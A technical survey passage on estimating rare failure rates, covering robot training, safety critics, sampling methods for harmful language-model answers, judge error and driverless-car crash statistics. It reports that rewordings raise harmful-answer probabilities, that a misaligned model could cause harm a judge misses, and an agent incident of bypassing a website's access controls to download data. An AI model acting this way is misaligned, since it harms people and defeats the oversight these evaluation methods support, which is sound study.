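More recent work uses importance sampling to improve agents as well as to test them. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a network to score how likely a robot is to fail in a given situation. They used the scores to find difficult situations for further training and then to measure the failure rate.

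One of the robots was a simulated Go2, which walks on four legs. At each step, the simulator could place in front of the robot one of 10,000 bumps or dips, which differed in position, width and height. In ordinary runs, the simulator chose among them with equal probability. In the test runs, when at least one had a high enough score, the simulator favoured those with higher scores but could still choose any of them. This approach requires full control over the terrain and its probabilities, but not over the robot's movements.

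The original robot failed in an estimated 3.58 of every 10,000 runs, based on 119,990 importance-sampled runs. Failures included falls, hard collisions, getting stuck and running out of time. After six rounds of extra training, the rate fell to 1.47 in 10,000. Much of this gain came at the end, when He and colleagues reduced the rate from 2.43 to 1.47 just by changing the score at which a specially trained policy took over from the original one.

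At least 681 of the original robot's test runs failed. About 43 failures would be expected in the same total number of ordinary runs, so the method produced at least 16 times as many. Those 43 failures would be enough to estimate the failure rate with a relative standard error of 15%, so counting failures in that many ordinary runs would be a practical way to check the weighted estimate.

Such a check matters because the same scores were used to guide the training, choose the policy in control and select the test terrain. If the scores are too low for a dangerous kind of terrain, the robot gets little practice on it, the specialist may not take over there, and the test seldom includes it. The weights keep the estimate unbiased, but a test of ordinary size could easily miss the problem.

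He and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. In 50 weighted trials, the estimated failure rate fell from 11% (95% interval 6.2 to 16.7%) to 3.7% (1.3 to 6.6%). The weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was only 12.4. Importance sampling can help when real trials are expensive, but 50 trials are too few to say much about catastrophes that happen once in thousands of attempts.

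### How closely safety critics match true failure rates

In reinforcement learning, a safety critic is a learned estimate of future danger that an agent can use while acting, for example to block a risky action. Many safety critics learn by TD, so one might expect their outputs to work as failure probabilities.

Few papers seem to measure how far learned estimates are from the true probabilities. *EigenSafe* points out that earlier critics typically learned values or scores that need not correspond to the probability of staying safe. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its estimates with the true probability that an agent reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state. The estimates were too pessimistic with a fixed discount, and a correction factor made them much less so.

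*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) warns that a critic can underestimate danger when it learns from data collected by a different policy, and that TD can make this error accumulate. A critic that estimates reward only needs to rank actions correctly, but one that underestimates danger may let an unsafe action through. To correct for this, the paper trains several critics and uses their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation. This raises the estimate of danger where the critics disagree, but it offers little protection if they all learned from data without the relevant failures.

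An underestimate can also affect the data the agent collects next. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) notes that underestimation can lead an agent to explore dangerous areas too much. The paper adds an extra cost in those areas and increases it when the critic's estimates appear too low.

*Arrive and Survive* (2026) identifies another cause of overconfidence, in agents that learn to reach goals by comparing the states that followed from different situations. When a failure ends an episode, the rest of its future is missing from the data, and a method that ignores this overestimates how well the agent will do. The paper's method corrects for this by also learning how much of the future the agent is likely to survive to see.

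Some designers deliberately bias their critics towards caution. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) pushes the estimated cost above a minimum level for actions that are unsafe or unlike those in the data. *Safety Modulation* (2025) instead adds a penalty during training to prevent the critic from overestimating danger. Either adjustment may improve an agent's behaviour, but a tester cannot treat the resulting values as failure probabilities without checking them against real outcomes.

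The balance of the training data can cause a much larger error. Failures are rare, so developers often train the critic on a higher proportion of them than the agent would normally encounter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) stores safe and unsafe experience separately and controls how much of each is used to train the critic. For the walking robot, He and colleagues kept only one in 100 of the ordinary time steps but all the steps just before a failure. This can make the odds of failure look about 100 times too high. They describe the output as a ranking of risks, not a calibrated probability.

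Suppose a tester trains a critic on the starting states of equal numbers of failed and safe episodes of the walk. Every episode starts at state 1, so the critic learns a failure probability of one half for that state, about 33,000 times the true value. The tester could correct this by multiplying the odds by the true ratio of failed to safe episodes, but that ratio already gives the failure probability.

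A critic with this error can still block risky actions well, because the developer can set the blocking threshold to suit the critic's own scores. *SEVI* (2026), a method for training robots safely, set its thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. The thresholds for predicted risk ranged from 0.44 to 0.65 across three tasks. Raising or lowering SEVI's thresholds by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9%.

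## Experiments on language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anyone who can read the probabilities can calculate the exact chance of any complete answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

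Importance sampling is straightforward because a language model computes the probability of each token it generates. If the proposal is a modified copy of the model, each token's factor in the importance weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Splitting is also easy because the text so far is the complete state, so a tester can copy a half-written answer and let the model finish it several times. TD with a separate value for each state has no similar advantage, because two long answers almost never pass through the same text, so they share no later states.

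The choice of prompt can also be random. Under greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most probable token, the same prompt always gets the same answer, so the prompt is the only source of randomness. Some studies fix the prompt and others vary it, so their probabilities are not directly comparable.

### When the model acts on something else

An agent that runs code or talks to a user receives replies it did not write. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the importance weight for a conversation with a simulated user. The user's replies cancel out, so the weight depends only on the model's own tokens. Any environment's responses cancel in the same way when the tester changes only the agent's choices.

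Testing agents makes other parts of the estimation harder. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic the simulated user is. The tester needs an isolated copy of the environment, because the proposal is a version of the agent chosen for doing damage more often. Splitting has to restore the environment along with the text, which is impossible after some actions, such as sending an email. Agents also produce very long outputs, over which small differences between the agent and the proposal compound.

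Angell and colleagues did not test conversations, or models that reason before they answer. For a reasoning model, the weight would have to include the reasoning tokens even if only the final answer matters.

### Harmful answers that appear on repetition

Their experiments show how much one can miss by checking only a single answer. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them, without using any jailbreak. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

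| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more requests after 1,000 samples each.

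Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, with a modified version of the model that misbehaves more often as the proposal. They used the cross-entropy criterion on a tenth of the requests to choose among several such versions, then used the chosen version for all the requests. The estimates matched those from counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

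The reference values were themselves imprecise, though, because each came from a count over 10,000 answers. For a request with a true probability of 1 in 10,000, that count has a relative standard error of 100% and is zero 37% of the time. The experiment excluded requests with a reference of zero, and for a request like this one, the nonzero counts overestimate the probability by 58% on average. So the experiment shows that 500 weighted samples can do about as well as 10,000 ordinary ones at probabilities this low, but not that either is accurate.

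Because these estimates need less computation, they also made it practical to study how wording affects the probability of harm. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning. The estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 0.19 with the worst rewording.

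Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect of wording, so the researchers checked the result on new answers. They took 100 of the requests and drew 100 answers to each from the unmodified models. For Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer with the original wording, compared with 61% with the wording that importance sampling had picked out as the worst. The estimates had therefore identified wordings that really were more likely to produce harmful answers, and the probability for one exact wording is evidently a poor guide to how often users will get them.

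### Checking estimates against known answers

To deal with the weak reference values, Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could work out separately. They tested 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Of these events, 246 occur when a particular token appears within the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens.

To get the reference value, they ran the original model normally and recorded the target token's probability at each step, whether or not the model drew it. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears, and averaging the sums over runs, gives an unbiased estimate of the probability that it appears in a run. About a million runs gave a relative standard error of 1.3% for an event with a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. Counting the runs in which the token appeared would take more than five trillion runs to reach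 the same precision.

In the walk, the same method would mean adding 0.1 for every visit to state 5. It would help much less than it does for tokens, reducing the episodes needed for a 10% error from 6.6 million to about 810,000, because so few episodes reach state 5. It works well for tokens because the model gives every token some probability at every step, so the event can always happen at the next step.

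#### Measuring the error

Mean squared error, even relative to the true probability, is a poor way to compare estimators here. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, counting over 1,000 runs has a relative mean squared error of one million, while a program that always answers zero has an error of exactly 1 and so rates a million times better. For example, Yang and colleagues' estimates for a token with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ were scattered and mostly too low, yet the improvement over counting in relative mean squared error was largest for that token.

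They use instead the 95th percentile of

|log₁₀(estimate / true probability)|

over many repeated estimates. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth, in either direction. An estimate of zero has infinite error. To reach a value of 1, counting needs about 3/p runs, because with fewer it returns zero more than 5% of the time.

#### Gains and losses

They propose retraining a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing from the original. For 50-token outputs of GPT-2 and probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, this method needed about 1,100 runs on average to get within a factor of ten, compared with 92 million for counting. Including training, which takes far longer than drawing those runs, the total was about 37 minutes of computing instead of 25 days, or more than 900 times faster. For events this rare, the average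 speedup was above 800-fold at all three output lengths and at every accuracy they report, the strictest being a factor of about three.

With only 128 runs after training, the typical 95th-percentile error for GPT-2 tokens rarer than 10⁻⁷ was 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15. Such estimates are crude but accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. Gemma-2 needed about four times as many runs as GPT-2 for 10-token outputs.

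The cross-entropy method, which refits a proposal to its best-scoring runs, did badly. Its usual weighted form hardly made the events more common. After 300 rounds, an event with a probability of 1.8 in a million turned up once in 64,000 runs. An unweighted version achieved useful gains on 10-token outputs but no measurable gains on 50-token outputs.

Ten further events required three words in the same 10-token output, either in a set order or in any order. These results for GPT-2 are for accuracy within a factor of ten:

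| Words required | Probability | Runs needed by counting | Runs needed by proposal | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and (in order) | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017-fold |
| a, the, king (in order) | 0.000030 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4-fold |
| the, was, connect (in order) | 0.0000013 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| the, was, and (any order) | 0.0066 | 455 | 256 | 0.007-fold |
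| the, was, connect (any order) | 0.0000037 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11-fold |

A saving below 1 means the method took longer than counting. For the most common event, training the proposal made the method about 146 times slower than counting. The method becomes faster than counting when the event's probability falls to a few in 100,000. Events that allow the words in any order are harder because the proposal has to cover every possible order.

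#### From tokens to harms

A token event shares one difficulty with a harmful answer, which is that the token can appear at many positions and after many different beginnings. A proposal that learns only some of these will underestimate the total probability.

The test also favors the method in other ways. For a single-token event, the training signal was the probability of that same token, and no equally direct signal is available for "the agent deletes important data". Yang and colleagues suggest training on something the harm requires, such as issuing a delete command. In a small preliminary test, a proposal trained on one token still gave usable estimates for events that also required other tokens, but the error grew with the mismatch between the training signal and the event. A serious failure by an agent probably also takes several steps, like the walk, and the gains were already much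 smaller for three words than for one. Yang and colleagues describe finding events that are realistic, rare and checkable as a research topic in itself.

### Sampling without a modified model

The alternatives avoid building a proposal model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, make a chain of answers, each an edited version of the last:

1. Start from any answer to the prompt.
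2. Cut it at a random point and let the original model write a new ending.
3. Accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours extreme scores.
4. Repeat many times, gradually strengthening the preference.

In the long run, the chain visits an answer x with probability proportional to e^(−λφ(x)) p(x), where p(x) is the answer's ordinary probability, φ is the score, and λ sets whether the chain favors high or low scores and how strongly. The factor multiplying p(x) is known up to a constant for each λ, so Dorman and colleagues could combine the chains and recover the original probabilities. In its basic form, the method needs only the model's answers, not its internal probabilities.

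One experiment estimated how often a model with eight million parameters, which writes simple children's stories, produces text that a standard readability formula rates as hard to read. Using about as many tokens as 4.2 million ordinary answers, the chains reached scores orders of magnitude less likely than any that ordinary sampling could measure.

The estimates assume that the chains have visited all the important kinds of extreme answer. Doubling the chains' length changed some of the tail estimates by nearly 100%, and Dorman and colleagues conclude only that these are probably of the right order of magnitude. They had no independent values to check the estimates against.

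Yang and colleagues supplied some by running the method on five of their token events, with 1.38 times the computing they allowed their own:

| True probability | Chain sampling | Retrained proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00062 | 0.00060 | 0.00062 |
| 0.000011 | 0.0000074 | 0.0000075 |
| 0.0000018 | 0 | 0.0000024 |
| 0.00000012 | 0 | 0.000000094 |
| 0.000000014 | 0 | 0.000000013 |

The chains never produced the three rarest tokens. A standard convergence check can still pass when this happens, because it tests whether the chains resemble one another, and they do when all of them have missed the event. The experiment is limited because researchers with a competing method ran it and used the same settings for every event. However, they gave the chains a smoothly varying score to follow, the target token's average log-probability. Dorman and colleagues recommend this kind of substitute when the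 event is nearly always absent.

#### Splitting half-written answers

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use splitting in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They keep a fixed number of partly written answers and, at regular points, sort them into groups that seem about equally promising. Each group then gets about the same number of continuations, however small its probability weight. The continuations share their group's weight equally, so the estimate is unbiased for any choice of groups.

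How well the method works depends on the grouping. The score is nearly useless early in an answer, because a story that will turn toxic may open like any other. Liu and colleagues therefore group early text by the model's internal activity, which can contain signs of what is coming, and group later text by the score.

In their main test, a small story-writing model produced text that a classifier judged toxic with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. The best grouping matched ordinary sampling with 2.2 times as many samples. Grouping by score alone did worse than ordinary sampling, at 0.4 times. By the same calculation, the method of Angell and colleagues came out at about 0.6 times, far below the 10 to 20 times they found in their own tests. The gap may reflect differences between the tasks, or less careful tuning, since researchers seldom tune a competing method as well as their own.

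The gain is twofold when measured by variance, but the methods differ more in how often they return zero. The best version did so in about 3% of repetitions, while counting with the same 14,336 samples would do so 84% of the time. The error measure of Yang and colleagues would also show a much larger difference than variance does.

The average estimates are weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues report that their averages came within 1 to 4% of the reference. Agreement as close as 1% is mostly luck, because the average of 40 repetitions this noisy has a standard error of about 25%, and the reference is based on only 13 toxic stories.

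For categories of requests on which Llama-3.1-8B had a failure rate of 2 to 4%, estimates from splitting varied at least as much as estimates from counting failures would have with the same 1,024 answers. Splitting did better than counting for a category with a failure rate of 0.25%. This is consistent with the driving tests, where splitting also helped only with the rarer failures.

A clear advantage of splitting is that its samples can be reused when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold after the runs were finished, which made the event nearly seven times as common. The existing splitting samples still gave nearly the right answer. Samples from two proposal-based methods gave estimates about 60% too low, because those proposals seldom produced the milder answers that now counted as harmful. The tester could build a new proposal,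 but that would mean repeating the work.

### Chance in the prompt

With greedy decoding, the quantity to estimate is the probability that a randomly drawn prompt triggers the behaviour. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies a version of this problem introduced by Wu and Hilton, in which the event is that a particular token becomes the model's top choice for the next token. The probabilities lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The paper's method works on the model's internal activations, which form a continuous space, instead of the text, whose separate tokens don't allow a gradual approach to the event. The event occurs in the region of this space where the target token's score minus the highest score among the other tokens is positive. When the difference is negative, its size shows how far away the event is.

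A tester who can only send prompts and read answers has no access to activations. For this case, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, built a distribution of prompts. They draw 200 random numbers from normal distributions and turn them into a string of 40 tokens, using a second, smaller model's representation of its vocabulary. Small changes to the numbers then make small changes to the prompt, which splitting requires. The score is the length of the answer or how repetitive it is.

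GPT-5.4's answers reached 20,000 tokens or more on about 1.3% of these prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was about 3 in 10,000, which was estimated by splitting with 3,700 answers. Counting long answers in a sample of that size would find about one on average. The relative standard error of splitting would be about 17% in ideal conditions, but the real error is higher because some copies are related. For GPT-5.4, counting would have worked nearly as well as splitting.

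Eshra and colleagues present these probabilities as a common measure for comparing models, not as rates that users would experience. The prompts are strings of tokens chosen by geometry, and changing the second model changed some estimates by a factor of 50 or more. For one Nemotron model, the share of overlong answers was 55% with one set of prompts and 0.9% with another. They checked four estimates by counting, and the results agreed, but they do not claim accuracy for much smaller probabilities.

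### Extending the line beyond the data

Another approach estimates the danger of some prompts and extrapolates to the many more that will arrive after release. Angell and colleagues do this in the simplest way. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts whose failure probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If one tested prompt in 1,000 scores above τ, the probability that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will do so is 63%. The formula assumes that new prompts are independent and resemble the tested ones. It also assumes that none will score above the highest score already seen, so it gives a probability of zero for any τ above that score.

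Its forecasts were accurate in their test, but the test was easy. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 rewordings to evaluation and used the other 70% to stand in for deployment, so almost every original request would have had rewordings in both sets.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to see past the worst tested prompt. They assume that the most dangerous of n prompts has a failure probability p(n) that follows

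−ln p(n) = C × n^(−a).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, supports a rule of this kind when the tail is of a common type called Gumbel. Fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation gives C and a.

Suppose the worst of 1,000 tested prompts fails with a probability of one in a million, and the fitted slope is a = 0.1. The forecast for the worst of a million prompts is about 1 in 1,000. A slope fitted to ten points can easily be off by a third. The forecast is 1 in 5,000 with a = 0.07 and 1 in 280 with a = 0.13. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts are sensitive to which prompts were in the evaluation.

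The assumption about the tail is a bigger worry than the noise. A smooth curve fitted to ordinary prompts cannot predict the effect of a new trick invented after release. The method also needs a failure probability for every tested prompt, and estimating these by repeated sampling took too much computation. As Angell and colleagues point out, Jones and colleagues instead used the probability of a specific, hand-written answer. Importance sampling could now give better estimates of the failure probabilities, but the method would still rely on the assumption about the tail.

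### When the judge errs more often than the model

For a token or the length of an answer, a program can tell with certainty whether the event happened. For harm, the tester needs a judge, usually another language model. Suppose the judge flags a fraction f of safe answers by mistake and misses a fraction m of harmful ones. The flagged share of all answers is then

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

If p is one in a million and f is one in 10,000, the flagged share is about 100 times the true probability. Taking more samples makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this error.

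False alarms by the judge could in principle explain the most striking result of Angell and colleagues, that at least one answer was flagged for 74% of the requests to Llama. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 7,400 would produce this figure even if every answer were safe. But the same judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo. If it errs equally often on every model and request, it wrongly flags at most about 1 safe answer in 50,000, and most of Llama's 74% is real.

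Much smaller estimates have no such protection. For single requests, Angell and colleagues list probabilities of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama and 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4. Both are far below any error rate established for the judge, so they are best read as "very low". To measure a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within 10%, the tester needs a judge with a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing that a judge meets this standard takes 300,000 answers known to be safe, with no false alarms.

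Importance sampling can hide the judge's false alarms. A proposal that produces many harmful answers produces few ordinary refusals, so the judge has few chances to misclassify one as harmful. The estimate may then omit most of the false alarms and happen to be closer to the true probability than the estimate from counting.

Searching for extreme scores also turns up the outputs for which the score is least reliable. Dorman and colleagues found that many of the stories their formula rated hardest to read were a syllable such as "ru" repeated dozens of times. The formula counted these long strings as long words. Such text is certainly a failure, but a different one from the difficult prose the formula was meant to detect.

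People can correct false alarms by reading a sample of the flagged answers and accounting for each answer's weight. Missed harms are harder to correct because they are scattered among a vast number of answers that nobody has reason to read. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could do harm that a judge does not detect, in which case any method would underestimate the model's failure probability.

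## Records of deployed systems

Simulators and test prompts include only the hazards and requests that someone thought of, and real operation can reveal others. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo had to recall its driverless taxis after some of them drove past ramp closures into construction sites. None of the testing before release had caught the fault.

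Operating records are still on-policy data, so they contain few serious failures. Driverless cars are the best example of what such records can establish, because their crashes and mileage are both public.

### The mileage calculation of 2016

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They took the human rates as 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The miles needed for 95% confidence were:

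| What the cars must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human rate, if they never fail | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row uses the rule of three again, and the bottom row allows a 20% chance that the test fails to show the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show, before the cars were released, that they were safe.

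The bottom row requires so many miles because a 20% improvement is small. If the true death rate were 80% below the human rate, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that it was lower.

### What 271 million miles can settle

Since then, driverless cars have built up their mileage by carrying passengers. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published percentages. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's own count and treat the human rate as exact:

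| Severity | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85 to 99%) |

Three crashes are enough to show that the rate of serious crashes is far below the human benchmark, but too few to estimate the rate precisely. It could be anywhere from 0.2 to 3.2 per 100 million miles.

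The figures for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have no serious crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

Waymo's death rate is still uncertain. The company does not report fatal crashes separately and says it has too few miles to compare them. At the 2013 rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, which gives three or four deaths. Waymo's three serious crashes include any fatal ones, so the number of fatal crashes in its comparison is between zero and three. If it is zero, the 95% upper bound is 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above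 the 2013 human rate. If it is three, the 95% interval is 0.2 to 3.2. Neither result would show whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The national rate is also only a rough guide because it includes freeways and rural roads.

With so few deaths, the estimated rate depends heavily on which ones are counted. In August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's comparison counts deaths regardless of fault, so it would include a death like this in any city it covers. One such death would add 0.37 per 100 million miles to the estimated rate, which is a third of the human rate.

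### Errors that more miles will not remove

For the common crashes, chance is no longer the main source of error. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%, which is outside the interval in the table. The human rate also has to count crashed vehicles, as Waymo's does, because counting crashes would make human drivers look much safer than they are. US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle.

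A study from outside the company reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years. That is a 68% reduction, with an interval of about 60 to 76% from chance variation in Waymo's count. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's own figure for injury crashes is 90%. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash and different periods, so they don't contradict each other, but neither measures how much safer the cars are in general.

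Waymo also pools data from every version of its software since driverless service began, so the pooled rate describes a mixture of policies and may not hold for the current one. It pools them because smaller groups would give less certain results. Suppose the newest version has driven 20 million miles. Human drivers would have had about four serious crashes over that distance, so if the new version had even one, a tester could not show with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers.

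### From near misses to crashes

Researchers can use extreme value theory to estimate the crash rate from near misses, which are much more common than crashes. They can score each near miss by its time to collision, which is zero at contact and otherwise is how long the two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction.

The tester sets a threshold u, such as 1.1 seconds, and treats every encounter with a smaller time to collision as a near miss. Let y be the amount by which the smallest time in an encounter falls below u. If the threshold is strict enough, the theory says that the chance of a near miss going further than y is approximately

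(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets how quickly near misses thin out and ξ sets the shape of the tail. The tester fits σ and ξ to the recorded near misses, then puts y = u into the formula to get the chance that a near miss ends in contact. Multiplying by the number of near misses per year gives the crash rate.

The result is very sensitive to the shape. With a threshold of 1.1 seconds and σ = 0.3, the formula gives:

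| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss is a crash |
|---|---|
| −0.15 | 1 in 205 |
| −0.20 | 1 in 742 |
| −0.25 | 1 in 20,736 |
| −0.30 | 0 |

When ξ is negative, the tail ends at y = σ/|ξ|. In the last row, the tail ends 0.1 seconds short of contact, so the fitted probability of a crash is zero.

The example walk is an easy case for this kind of extrapolation. Of 10,000 episodes, about 1,000 reach state 2, 110 reach state 3 and 12 reach state 4, so the number falls about ninefold with each further state. Extending this pattern to state 6 estimates the failure probability with a relative standard error of about 34%, compared with 258% for counting failures in the same log.

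But the extrapolation works only because the last step follows the same rule as the earlier ones. Suppose an emergency brake acts only in state 5 and cuts the chance of stepping up from 0.1 to 0.01. The estimate is then about ten times too high, and nobody could detect the error from a log with perhaps one visit to state 5. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states the assumption that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to unobserved levels. On the road, this means that near misses and crashes must have the same causes. They may not, because a driver who brakes just in time has seen the danger, while one who crashes may never have seen it.

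Researchers have applied the method to sensor data from driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026).

#### A check against crash records

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) compared such estimates with police records for five junctions in Leeds. The near misses came from a traffic simulator trained on over 1,000 hours of real driving, none of it chosen to match these junctions. They simulated the morning peak hour five times at each junction. They made one set of predictions by fitting a curve to each simulated hour and averaging the results, and another by fitting one curve to all five hours together.

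These are the crashes per year at four of the junctions:

| Junction | Police records, 2021–2023 (95% interval) | Near misses, hours fitted separately | Near misses, hours fitted together | Crashes in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 (0.21 to 2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| c | 0.67 (0.08 to 2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| d | 2.67 (1.15 to 5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| e | 0.33 (0.01 to 1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

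With separate fits, the predictions fell inside the interval at all five junctions. With joint fits, they did so at three.

The score of five out of five is weak evidence because the records contain only one to eight crashes per junction, which makes the intervals wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would have scored the same. The crashes had already happened, so the study does not show that near misses can forecast later crashes. The prediction for junction b also fell from 1.79 in the separate fit to 0.01 in the joint fit, although both fits used the same near misses.

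Liu and colleagues also scale up from the peak hour as if all 8,760 hours of the year were equally busy, which makes the predictions too high. Their published formula leaves out the number of near misses, which makes the predictions too low. For junction d, that formula gives about six crashes a year with the rounded parameters from the joint fit, the same order of magnitude as the published 2.11. Multiplying by the number of near misses would give far more. The predictions may therefore agree with the police records partly because errors cancel.

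### Sampling error and model error

The last column of the table compares a simulated crash rate directly with the rate on the road. At junction d the simulator produced 27 crashes in five hours. A count of 27 has a relative standard error of only 19%, but the resulting rate is nearly 18,000 times the recorded one. Even if the simulated cars crashed only during the peak hour of each day, the rate would be over 700 times too high. Liu and colleagues blame the training data, which contained too few crashes for the simulator to learn how people cause them.

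The 19% is sampling error, which comes from the limited number of runs. The factor of 18,000 is model error, the difference between the simulator and the world. Importance sampling, the cross-entropy method and splitting reduce only sampling error, so they would have reached the wrong rate for junction d sooner and with a narrower interval.

A small error in the simulator can cause a large error in the estimated failure probability. Suppose the real walk steps up with probability 0.12, but the simulator uses 0.10. The true failure probability is then 1 in 24,600, 2.7 times the simulated one. Thirteen importance-sampled episodes in the simulator would still give an estimate of about 1 in 66,430, with a relative standard error of 10%.

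Ordinary operating records can show this kind of error long before they include a catastrophe. About 2,000 recorded steps of the real walk, or 1,600 episodes, would distinguish 0.12 from 0.10 fairly reliably. But they would include little data on state 5, which the agent seldom visits and where the simulator may be least accurate.

Waymo supplements its thin record of deaths with a simulation of this sort. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers have, but it cannot reveal new ways the software might fail, such as driving into a construction site.

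### Incidents without a denominator

There are incident reports for deployed AI agents but, so far, little data on how much the agents are used, comparable to mileage for vehicles. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Some of the cases happened during internal testing rather than in released products.

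Forlini doesn't give the number of runs that produced the 19 cases, so we can't calculate a failure rate. The rate would be about 1 in 53,000 if there were a million runs, and about 1 in 53 million if there were a billion.

The number of cases is also uncertain. Most date from May or June, but OpenAI found or disclosed them months later, so a low count for recent months may only mean that nobody has found the incidents yet. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs, which could raise the count even if the agents behave better. It has also cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, so agents in earlier runs had opportunities for harm that agents in later runs do not.

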